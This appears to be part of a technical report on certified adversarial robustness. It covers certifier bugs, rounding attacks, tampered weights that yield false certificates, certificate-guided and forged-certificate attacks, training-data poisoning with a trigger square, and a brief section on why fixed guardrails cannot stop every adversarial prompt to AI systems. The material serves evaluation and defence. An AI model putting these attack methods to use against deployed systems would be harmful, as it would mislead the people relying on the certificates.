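The organisers made the check on counterexamples stricter in 2026. Earlier editions allowed small violations of the stated limits. If a pixel could go up to 0.5, for example, a tool might submit a counterexample with the pixel at 0.500001. The network could be wrong there but right everywhere within the limits, so this counterexample and a rival's proof could both count as correct. The new procedure has two steps:

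1. The input must obey the limits exactly.
2. The organisers run the network in a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any rival's proof. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the rivals keep theirs too.

Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points when an output is extremely close to the boundary.

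The competition report lists the following errors in the main track:

| Tool | Correct answers | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | Sentence classification (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | Sentence classification (86) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | Sentence classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | Encoded logic formulas (14) |
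| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Shifted handwritten digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Generated camera images (2) |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | Encoded logic formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | A new version of SoundnessBench (1) |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no errors. The error counts include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so they do not measure soundness alone. Agate accounts for 84% of the total. It was an early prototype by a single developer, and a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted. It received 661 penalties on sentence classification, where 662 of the properties are false, so it had probably recognised nearly all of the violations but could not submit valid counterexamples.

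SobolBox's low count, on the other hand, makes it look more reliable than it is. It estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, and its developer calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with 204 such proofs. On the camera images it was credited with nine, one more than either of the two leading tools.

α,β-CROWN lost first place on the new SoundnessBench because of its single error. It solved 59 of the 60 problems, but the penalty reduced its score from 590 points to 440, and Vibecheck won with 53 solved problems and no errors.

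### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers write out each proof so that a separate program can check it. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), the proof would list two cases, x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5, and explain why y cannot be negative in each. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole range and that each explanation is correct, so it can be much simpler than the verifier, which had to find the split. If a bug in the verifier produces a faulty proof, the checker should reject it.

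Omri Isac's group published a proof-producing verifier in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since worked on generating and checking proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that the 2022 method is tied to one verifier, so it cannot test most others. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### A certifier with verified code

Another remedy is to prove that the certifier's code is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this for a certifier that uses Lipschitz constants. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and it calculates with exact fractions. Dafny confirmed that whenever the program certifies an output, every input within the ℓ2 radius gets the same answer.

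Tobler and colleagues also examined an earlier certifier by Klas Leino's group and found three flaws that an attacker could exploit:

- **Wrong constants for small weights.** They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which barely changes the network's true Lipschitz constants. The program then computed constants that were far too small. For an ordinary, non-robust digit classifier, it reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified test images, so true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.
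- **Ties.** If all the class scores were equal, the program certified the answer at any radius, although the slightest change could break the tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such a tie.
- **Rounding to zero.** For extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz constant was zero, as if no change to the input could affect the output.

They reported the first two to the developers as bugs.

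The earlier certifier also relied on power iteration, a standard way to estimate the most a matrix can stretch a vector. It repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector, which turns towards the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the true value from below, but a certificate needs an upper limit. If the true maximum stretch factor is 3 and the program stops at 2.9, the certified radius is about 3% too large. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead, which approaches the true value from above.

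### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, which can make a certified radius slightly too large. The three-pixel model from earlier has an exact ℓ2 radius of 0.10/√3 = 0.05773… at its original picture. A program that rounded to three decimals would certify 0.058. A change of 0.0579 in the worst direction lowers the score by 0.1003, from 1.10 to just under 1, so the model outputs "no" inside the certified ball.

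Real programs keep about 7 or 16 significant digits, so the gap is usually far smaller, but an attacker can still find it. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, compute the direction to the nearest point on the decision boundary, move the input by the certified radius in that direction, and try many neighbouring floating-point numbers. Ordinary PGD would miss these examples, because the differences that matter can be as small as the 13th decimal place.

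When standard software measured the size of the change, the attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs for random linear classifiers. On MNIST, it succeeded on up to 23% for a linear classifier and up to 15% for a neural network. Rounding can also make a change look smaller than it is, so Jin and colleagues repeated the test with a guaranteed upper limit on the change's size, and the success rates were lower but still above zero.

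Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a reliable fix, because the error depends on the data and on the number of calculations. In some cases, Jin and colleagues' attack still worked after they reduced the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. With three decimals, it would put the three-pixel model's radius between 0.057 and 0.058, and the program would certify 0.057.

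Jin and colleagues attacked each input at the limit of what the certifier allowed, so these success rates do not mean that 15% of ordinary certificates are false. Most evaluations use one fixed radius, which is well below the limit for most certified inputs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested the verified Dafny certifier on ordinary models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the standard ℓ2 radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. A search over all 32-bit inputs did find some, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

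Rounding is therefore unlikely to change certified accuracy noticeably for normally trained models at the usual precision and radii. The coding bugs described above did much more damage. Rounding becomes a serious concern when someone else supplies the weights.

### When the deployed network differs

The Dafny certifier's proof assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step. Murray showed that an attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding error large. The attack adds a constant of at least a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracts its effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, and the Lipschitz constants do not change. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 1.2346 and subtracting it again gives 1.25.

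| Test set | Radius | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points on each test set, so a user who downloaded such a model would have little reason to suspect it.

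Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not help, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead computes a separate limit D on how much rounding could change the gap between two class scores anywhere in the ball. The usual test requires the gap to exceed L · ε, where L is the gap's Lipschitz constant. The new test in effect requires it to exceed L · ε + D. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where Murray recovered most of the loss by measuring a more precise run of the network before deployment.

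Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python, so it could contain the kind of coding bug that the Dafny certifier rules out. Rounding in the network could still make the Dafny certifier's certificates false.

Murray's altered models are the closest documented case of a deployed network that differs from the verified one. A more ordinary difference could arise if a developer retrains a model after certification, or stores its weights with fewer digits to save memory. When Murray ran the unaltered networks with 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at radii of 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32-bit numbers but still well below the standard radii. The same weights can also give slightly different outputs in different software, so the competition's organisers fixed the version they used to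 check counterexamples. A developer can avoid most of these differences by certifying the exact file that will run, at the precision it will use.

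## When a valid certificate is read as promising too much

A certificate can be free of bugs and rounding errors and still mislead people, because many assume it guarantees more than it does. It guarantees only that a model's answer stays the same within a stated distance of one input. A user may take it to mean that the answer is right, that nobody has tampered with the input, or that the model is secure in general.

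### From a constant answer to an untouched input

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that a certificate cannot tell a user whether an input is an adversarial example. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A certificate at an input guarantees that the model gives one answer throughout a ball around it.
2. The guarantee holds whether or not that answer is right.
3. The certifier has only the input it receives, and an altered input can also be surrounded by inputs with the same answer.
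4. A certificate alone therefore cannot show that an input is untouched.

Their example is a classifier that always gives the same answer. Like the earlier program that called every scan healthy, it gets a certificate for every input at any radius, even if someone has altered the input.

The same can happen with a model that does respond to its input. The three-pixel model from the earlier sections answers "yes" for the picture (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.058. If an attacker moves each pixel by 0.08 in the worst direction, to (0.42, 0.28, 0.72), the score falls to 0.86, which is 0.14 below the threshold. The model then wrongly answers "no" with a certified radius of 0.14/√3 ≈ 0.081, which is larger than the radius for the correct answer.

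A model's answer can also stay the same when it should change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that changes the digit in a handwritten image without changing the model's answer. The attack could reduce the true accuracy of adversarially trained and certified models to that of random guessing. A certificate that covers such a change is valid, but its ball is so large that it includes images of different digits.

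Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict the position paper. They show that if a system answers only when it can certify the input at radius ε, and otherwise abstains, then no input it answers is an adversarial example. The proof assumes that the attacker moved the original input by at most ε. The original is then inside the certified ball around the altered input, so both get the same answer.

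The two results are compatible because the theorem depends on that assumption, which the system cannot check without the original. In the three-pixel example, the attacker's change has an ℓ2 size of 0.08 × √3 ≈ 0.139, yet a system with ε = 0.04 would accept the altered picture and answer "no".

A system like this can also abstain when the attacker stays within the limit. If the attacker moves the original picture by 0.04 in the worst direction, the answer is still "yes", but the remaining radius is only 0.018, so the system abstains. An original generally needs a certified radius of 2ε to be sure of passing the check after an attack of size ε. Certified accuracy at ε therefore overstates how often the system would answer correctly under attack.

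### Whether certificates help attackers

The position paper also warns that publishing certificates can help attackers. The main evidence comes from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, designed an attack that uses certificates in two stages:

1. No adversarial example lies within the certified radius, so the attacker steps slightly beyond it, in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the top two classes. The attacker repeats this until the answer changes.
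2. The wrong answer now has a certified radius too. Any shorter step keeps the answer wrong, so the attacker moves back towards the original by almost that distance, and repeats this to make the change smaller.

In the three-pixel model, one step 10% longer than the certified radius lowers the score from 1.10 to 0.99, which changes the answer immediately.

The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.5. The median sizes cover successful attacks only.

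| Test set | Success, with certificates | Success, PGD | Median ℓ2 change, with certificates | Median ℓ2 change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new attack needed changes 7% to 10% smaller, with almost the same success rate, and it was about four times as fast on CIFAR-10. The difference on ImageNet looks much larger, but the new attack failed on more images there, and those were probably the harder ones. Some of the advantage may also come from the second stage, since PGD, as the team describes it, never moves back towards the original image. An attacker without certificates could do something similar by testing points on the line between the altered image and the original.

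The experiment also does not show that keeping certificates secret would protect a model. Its attacker could compute gradients and knew the noise level, and anyone with that access can calculate the certificates by running noisy copies of an input through the model. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the vote shares and σ are enough to reconstruct a certificate, and they recommend releasing only the predicted class. Publishing the radius would give more new information to an outsider who can only send inputs to the system, but the experiment did not test that case.

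Other attacks also use certificates that nobody has published. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (Qu, Li and Wang, 2023) describes an attack on programs that label every pixel of an image. The attacker estimates a certified radius for each pixel from the program's output on noisy copies, then concentrates on the pixels with the smallest radii. This reduced pixel accuracy by up to 50% more than PGD did. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) applies the idea to neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network.

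Certificates remain valid under the certificate-guided attack. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the median change it found was 56% larger than the certified radius. Developers can use such an attack to measure how conservative their certificates are, because the distance to the nearest adversarial example must lie between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful change.

### Forged certificates

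An attacker may want the wrong answer to come with a convincing certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the Shadow Attack for this purpose. It has no fixed radius. Instead, it looks for the change δ that maximises

L(x + δ) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂T(δ) − λ₃D(δ)

L is large when the model confidently gives a wrong answer. For randomised smoothing, the attack averages L over 400 noisy copies of the image, to make the model give most of them the same wrong label. The other terms penalise overall shifts in colour (C), roughness (T) and differences between the red, green and blue changes (D). The λs set the weights of these penalties. The resulting change is smooth and mostly makes areas lighter or darker, so it can look natural even when its ℓ2 size is large.

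The table gives the average certified radius for smoothed classifiers, before and after the attack.

| Test set | σ | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

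Ghiasi and colleagues write that the forged radii are larger on average than the genuine ones. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. But they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have produced larger radii.

They also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the networks gave certified wrong answers for about 33% of the altered images, but certified right answers for only 28% to 29% of the unaltered ones. The results at 2/255 are unclear because the text gives a forgery rate of roughly 15%, while the table implies 46% to 50%.

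#### Smaller changes

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) showed that much smaller changes can be enough to forge a certificate. Its attack, GhostCert, divides the image into natural regions and alters only the five that matter most to the classifier. In one example from ImageNet, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack forged a radius of 1.14 with an ℓ2 change of 13.28, while GhostCert forged 1.23 with a change of 4. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, these changes would be about 8.7 and 2.6 grey levels per colour value. The team used 1,000 noisy copies, which can certify a radius of at most 1.23 at σ = 0.5, so if that was the noise level, every copy of the altered photograph got the same wrong label.

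The GhostCert paper tested changes of size 2 to 10 against three defences: a smoothed network, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a transformer. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly 100% of images against the ensemble, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. Against DensePure, which the paper considers the most effective of the three defences, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the size of the change.

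These rates overstate how often GhostCert forged a certificate. According to the paper's appendix, an attack without a chosen target class counts as successful whenever the classifier does not certify the original label, even if the classifier abstains. Abstentions can be very common, as in targeted attacks of size 2 on the single network at σ = 0.5, where the classifier abstained on 84% of images.

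The targeted results are more informative because an attack succeeds only if it obtains a certificate for the class the attacker chose. GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of images for the ensemble at σ = 0.25. In a test on 20 images at σ = 0.5, it succeeded on none with changes of size 2 and on 30% with changes of size 10.

In an online study, people judged GhostCert's images more natural than those from the Shadow Attack 58% to 74% of the time. They were comparing two altered images, so the study does not show whether they would notice the changes if they saw an altered image beside the original.

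#### Why the theorems still hold

Leaving aside smoothing's small chance of error, the model gives only one answer within each certified ball. If an original x and an altered input x′ get different answers, their balls cannot overlap, so the attacker's change must be at least as large as the two radii together:

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ r(x) + r(x′)

In the GhostCert example, the radii of 0.40 and 1.23 add up to 1.63, which is less than the attacker's change of 4. Only a different answer within 0.40 of the original or within 1.23 of the altered photograph would contradict the theorem. Both teams state that the forged certificates are valid.

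The attacks refute the idea that a large radius indicates a correct answer. A system that rejected every image with a radius below 0.5 would have rejected the original photograph and accepted the altered one.

### The case for certifying small changes

Mangal and colleagues make the best case for certificates for ℓp distances, the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They concede that certified defences have seen little practical use and that real attackers do not limit themselves to small changes. Still, they consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement for using a model where security is critical.

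This argument is persuasive where attackers who can make large changes can also make small ones. Someone who can replace a whole scan can also adjust its pixels, so a model that fails against small changes will fail against that attacker too. Passing a test against small changes proves much less, because the same attacker can still make large ones. The argument is weaker for loan applications, where the applicant cannot alter every field and a model may fail only against changes that nobody could make.

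Mangal and colleagues also doubt that anyone can formally define which images mean the same thing to a person. A developer could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. The distance between two images is a crude measure of similarity, but it is precise enough for a verifier to prove claims about it.

They also argue that certificates end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it, since no later attack within the stated radius can overturn a valid certificate. Mangal and colleagues extend the guarantee from single inputs to a whole population by proving that accuracy under attack cannot fall below the population's certified accuracy if every attacker stays within ε. The proof assumes that no permitted change alters the right answer, and the attack on handwritten digits exploits this assumption.

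A certificate guarantees that no change to the input within a stated radius will alter the model's prediction, so inventing a better attack does not invalidate it. Forged certificates do not break the guarantee either, because the forgers went beyond the radius that the original's certificate covered. However, the guarantee does not help a user who receives an input without knowing how far someone has moved it.

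The loss in clean accuracy that CTBench measured also remains. Mangal and colleagues cite a proof that, if the classes are far enough apart, there is a model that is accurate, robust and easy to certify. But they accept that developers may not be able to train such a model.

### From test inputs to future inputs

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so a model can score perfectly and still fail on new inputs. Suppose a program stores every test scan with its diagnosis. It returns the stored diagnosis for any scan within an ℓ2 distance of 1 of a stored one, and "healthy" for all others. If the test scans are more than 2 apart, its certified accuracy at radius 1 is 100% and every certificate is valid, but it will miss almost every tumour in new patients.

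A test set limits this risk if the developers never used it for training or tuning and it is a random sample of future inputs. Hoeffding's inequality then implies, with 95% confidence, that the certified accuracy on future inputs is at most √(ln 20/(2n)) below the measured figure, where n is the number of test inputs. This margin is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images and 5.5 for 500.

Neither condition is safe to assume. CTBench tuned its networks on the test set, and a scan from a new hospital does not come from the same population as the test scans.

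### From one distance to another

A model that is more robust than another under one distance may be less robust under a different one. Qu and colleagues assume otherwise when they write that a pixel with a larger certified ℓ2 radius also has a larger ℓ∞ radius. Suppose a program labels two parts of a picture:

| Label | Depends on | Margin | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three pixels, equally | 0.10 | 0.10/√3 ≈ 0.058 | 0.10/3 ≈ 0.033 |
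| B | One pixel | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Label A is more robust under ℓ2 and label B under ℓ∞. The mistake does little harm in the attack, which uses the radii only as a rough guide to weak pixels, but it would matter more to a developer choosing between two defences. Neither radius covers changes such as rotation or an added sticker, which need the separate certificates described in the section on driving.

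### From altered inputs to poisoned training data

The certificates described so far concern evasion, in which the attacker changes an input to a trained model. They do not show that the training data was free of tampering. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small white square in one corner to the training data, all labelled "speed limit". The developer doesn't notice, trains a network on the data, and certifies the network on ordinary stop signs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

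A poisoned network can have valid certificates and high certified accuracy even if it answers "speed limit" whenever someone puts a white square on a stop sign. On a black background, a white square of 10 × 10 pixels is an ℓ2 change of about 17, which is far outside the certified balls. Separate certificates against poisoning typically guarantee that the model's answer to a given input will stay the same if an attacker alters no more than a certain number of training examples.

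## Designing an evaluation that does not overstate its result

Many of the overstated results in the earlier sections could have been avoided by decisions made before the test. The steps below put those decisions in order:

1. Name the harm and the attacker.
2. Derive the perturbation set from what that attacker can do.
3. Fix the data, radii, computing budgets and metrics before seeing any results.
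4. Tune every defence equally.
5. Run adaptive attacks and a verifier, or another certification method, on the same inputs.
6. Report the share of inputs that remain undecided.
7. Repeat the test on data from another site or period.
8. State when the result expires.

The worked example is a chest X-ray classifier. **The classifier, the hospitals and all their figures are invented.**

### The attacker and the permitted changes

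An insurer wants to use the classifier to check claims for pneumonia treatment. The attacker is a clinic that alters a healthy patient's scan so that the classifier labels it as pneumonia. If the attack succeeds, the insurer pays a false claim and the patient's record contains a false diagnosis. The clinic has no reason to alter a scan that already shows pneumonia, so the main test set contains only scans without it. The evaluators also need some scans with pneumonia, because a classifier that labels every scan as healthy would get a perfect score on the main set.

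The insurer converts each scan to 224 × 224 pixels in 256 shades of grey. Radiologists audit some of the claims, so the clinic has to keep its changes invisible. In a trial, the auditors miss changes of up to four grey levels per pixel but notice changes of eight. The evaluators therefore let the attacker change every pixel by up to four grey levels.

They plan to certify the classifier with randomised smoothing. A scan has 50,176 pixels, so the ℓ2 ball that contains all these changes has a radius of 4/255 × √50,176 ≈ 3.51. For changes of one grey level, the radius is 0.88. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) rearranges the formula for smoothing's ceiling to give the noise level whose largest certifiable radius is r:

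σ = r / Φ⁻¹(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the lower confidence bound on the vote share when all the noisy copies agree. With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of one in a million per scan, Φ⁻¹(ℓ) is about 3.0. Certifying against a change of one grey level therefore requires a σ of at least 0.29, and four grey levels require at least 1.17. Noise at that second level has a σ larger than the range from black to white and would hide most of the scan.

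The evaluators therefore certify one grey level and test four by attack alone. Their certificates will cover only part of what the clinic can do, and they have to state this in the final claim.

### Decisions before the test

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Main test data | 500 scans without pneumonia from Hospital A and 500 from Hospital B, one per patient |
| Other test data | 200 scans with pneumonia from each hospital |
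| Radii | One and four grey levels per pixel |
| Certificates | σ = 0.5, 10,000 noisy copies, failure probability of one in a million per scan |
| Attack | At least 200 steps from each of five starting points, with gradients averaged over 100 noisy copies |
| Main metric | Certified accuracy at one grey level |
| Tuning | 40 training runs per defence, using separate scans |

Across the 1,000 main scans, the chance of even one false certificate is at most 0.1%. The evaluators used the tuning scans to choose σ = 0.5. They gave every rival defence the same 40 tuning runs, because CTBench showed how much of a newer method's lead can come from unequal tuning.

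Nobody can plan an adaptive attack completely in advance, because attackers learn from failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. The plan therefore sets a minimum budget and lets the attackers add to it, since additional attacks cannot make the defence look stronger. The attackers should also record what failed. Tramèr and colleagues point out that papers typically describe only the final, successful attack, so readers cannot learn how its designers found it.

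### Results for the same scans

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when unaltered | 450 (90%) | 425 (85%) |
| Correct after attacks, one grey level | 390 (78%) | 330 (66%) |
| Correct and certified, one grey level | 300 (60%) | 235 (47%) |
| Undecided, one grey level | 90 (18%) | 95 (19%) |
| Correct after attacks, four grey levels | 205 (41%) | 150 (30%) |
| Pneumonia detected in unaltered scans | 176 of 200 (88%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

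An undecided scan survived the attacks but has no certificate, so it may or may not be robust. True robust accuracy on Hospital A's test scans is therefore between 60% and 78%. The attackers also tested the certified scans to look for false certificates, and checked for signs that their attacks were weak.

### Sampling error

The 500 scans are a sample of those the insurer will receive. If a share p of n scans has a certificate, the usual 95% margin is:

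1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 0.043

The certified accuracy at Hospital A is 60%, give or take 4.3 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 2,000 scans. The 78% accuracy under attack has a margin of 3.6 points so, allowing for chance in both figures, true robust accuracy at this hospital is between about 56% and 82%.

This formula is unreliable for small groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence of problems in evaluations with a few hundred items or fewer. Suppose 40 of Hospital A's scans come from portable bedside machines, and only two of those scans have a certificate. The formula gives 5% ± 6.8 points, a range that extends below zero. An exact binomial interval runs from 0.6% to 16.9%. When 60% of 500 scans have a certificate, the two methods give nearly the same interval.

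The formula also assumes the scans are independent. If the 500 scans came from 125 patients with four each, and each patient's four scans always had the same result, the test would contain only 125 independent results and the margin would double to 8.6 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that, in tests of language models, allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error. The plan avoids this by using one scan per patient.

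Certified accuracy is 13 points lower at Hospital B, with a margin of about 6 points on the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But two hospitals give very little information about how much a third might differ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that standard corrections understate the uncertainty when there are few sources. The evaluators should therefore report the two hospitals separately. Averaging them to 53.5%, with a margin based on 1,000 scans, would make the result look more general than it is.

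Comparing two defences can take far more data than a typical test set provides. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that medical classification papers used a median test set of 500 images, and that models typically differed by about one percentage point. Its simulations suggest that showing a one-point improvement in accuracy convincingly takes a test set at least eight times as large, or about 4,000 images.

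### One noise level at a time

Larger radii favour more noise, so papers often list the best result at each radius, even if the results come from different noise levels. The certified accuracies on ImageNet from Sun and colleagues show the effect of this practice.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
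| Best result at each radius | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| Noise chosen for each image, same classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |

Nobody can deploy the system in the third row, because a hospital has to choose σ before a scan arrives, without knowing how much an attacker has altered it. With σ = 0.5 the hospital gets no certificates at radius 2, and with σ = 1 it loses 18 points of clean accuracy. It also cannot run both classifiers and return the answer with the larger radius, because that would repeat the flaw in HyCAS's combined certificate.

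The fourth row shows dual randomised smoothing, described earlier, which a hospital could deploy. It scores 7 to 12 points below the third row at every radius. Tuning the classifier for this task narrows but does not close the gap.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* also lists the best σ for each radius, but it gives each classifier's clean accuracy beside it. The classifier with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has 67% clean accuracy, and the one with 12% at radius 3 has 44%. Listing the best results is reasonable for comparing training methods across noise levels. For a product, the evaluator should choose one σ on the tuning data and report the certified accuracy at every radius for that σ.

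### Wording the claim

The invented results support this claim:

> We tested version 1.0 with σ = 0.5 on 500 scans without pneumonia from Hospital A. For 60% of them (95% interval: 56% to 64%), it gave the correct answer and a certificate that changing every pixel by up to one grey level would not alter that answer. At Hospital B the figure was 47% (43% to 51%). Our attacks within the same limit left 78% and 66% correct, so 18% and 19% of scans were neither certified nor misclassified under attack. Changes of four grey levels, which our auditors did not notice, reduced accuracy to 41% and 30%. Few bedside scans had certificates (2 of 40 at Hospital A).

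Two shorter versions overstate it. The words in bold go too far.

| Overstatement | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "The classifier is **certified** to resist **attacks** on **78%** of scans." | The 78% comes from attacks that failed, and only 60% have certificates. "Attacks" leaves out the limit of one grey level. Without that limit, "certified" can also sound like product approval. |
| "Even if **someone tampers with the scan**, the classifier is **guaranteed** to be right for **60% of patients**." | The clinic can make changes four times as large without the auditors noticing. The certificates concern the tested scans, so 60% is only an estimate for future ones. It comes from one hospital and excludes patients with pneumonia. |

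When a headline has no room for the full claim, a shorter version such as "60% certified against changes of one grey level at one hospital" is still accurate enough.

### When the result expires

A valid certificate for a tested scan holds as long as the classifier, σ and the software stay the same. But a better attack can lower the 78%, and a change in patients or X-ray machines can make all the percentages unrepresentative. The insurer in the example treats the attack results as valid for twelve months and repeats the test earlier if a hospital replaces its machines.

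After retraining, the developers need new certificates for every scan. Compression, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, also changes the classifier, but a cheaper check may be enough. If the compressed network disagrees with the original on a share d of the noisy copies of a scan, the winner's vote share falls by at most d. The new radius is then at least:

σΦ⁻¹(p − d)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.989, the original network's radius is about 1.15. If the compressed network disagrees with the original on a share d of noisy copies, and d is at most 0.005, its radius is at least 1.07, which is more than the 0.88 needed to cover a change of one grey level. If the two networks agree on 2,800 noisy copies, the evaluators can conclude that d is below 0.005, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. They add this to the original certificate's chance of error. Certifying the compressed network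 from scratch would take 10,000 copies. The same check works when the insurer moves the classifier to a different processor, where rounding may change a few votes.

Conventional security products face a similar problem. Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University explains in an interview (Zorz, 2026, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*) that a Common Criteria certificate, a widely used form of product approval, covers one version of a product in one configuration, assessed against claims the vendor wrote. In her team's analysis, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products, excluding smartcards, became public after certification. Products stay in use for years after their assessment, so this does not show that the laboratories did poor work, but a buyer should ask what has changed since the test.

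### NIST's result on fixed defences

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their defences continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The proof concerns systems that accept text and must refuse certain requests. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of rules for proving mathematical statements leaves some true ones unproved. The argument has three main steps:

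1. There are infinitely many prompts that a policy forbids, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.
2. For any number n, some of these prompts cannot be produced by any program of length n or less.
3. If a checker could prove this about a particular prompt, a short program could search for the proof and output the prompt. For large n, that program would be shorter than n, which is a contradiction.

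The proof therefore shows that a checker cannot establish certain facts about how complex a prompt is. It does not fully justify the further conclusion that some forbidden prompt will get past the guardrails. A filter that blocks every prompt would be useless, but it would let no forbidden prompt through. The practical advice is still sound, because attackers keep finding new ways past the guardrails of language models.

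Certificates are still possible for the X-ray classifier, because each covers only one scan and a bounded set of changes. NIST's advice does apply to what the certificates leave out, such as changes of four grey levels or a clinic that submits another patient's scan. Each update to the classifier invalidates its existing certificates, so a developer who follows the advice should repeat certification for every release.

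### Automated test suites

Software can run much of this procedure. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents Auto-ART, a free tool with more than 50 attacks. The tool first checks for masked gradients, then attacks the model under several distance measures and compares the results with preset thresholds. It can also send an alert when accuracy drops by more than 5%, which would help a developer notice that an old result no longer applies.

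Testing several distance measures is useful because a user who sees only the ℓ∞ score can miss a model's weakness under the others. On ten CIFAR-10 models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, the worst result across distances was on average 23.5 points below the ℓ∞ result, though the size of this gap depends on the radius chosen for each distance.

The check for masked gradients is less convincing. It detected 11 of 12 known cases, but Talluri chose its threshold to get that result on the same 12 cases. Even without this problem, the true detection rate could be as low as 62%. The check's main sign of masking is a large average gradient, so that part of the check would miss the rounded three-pixel model described earlier, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

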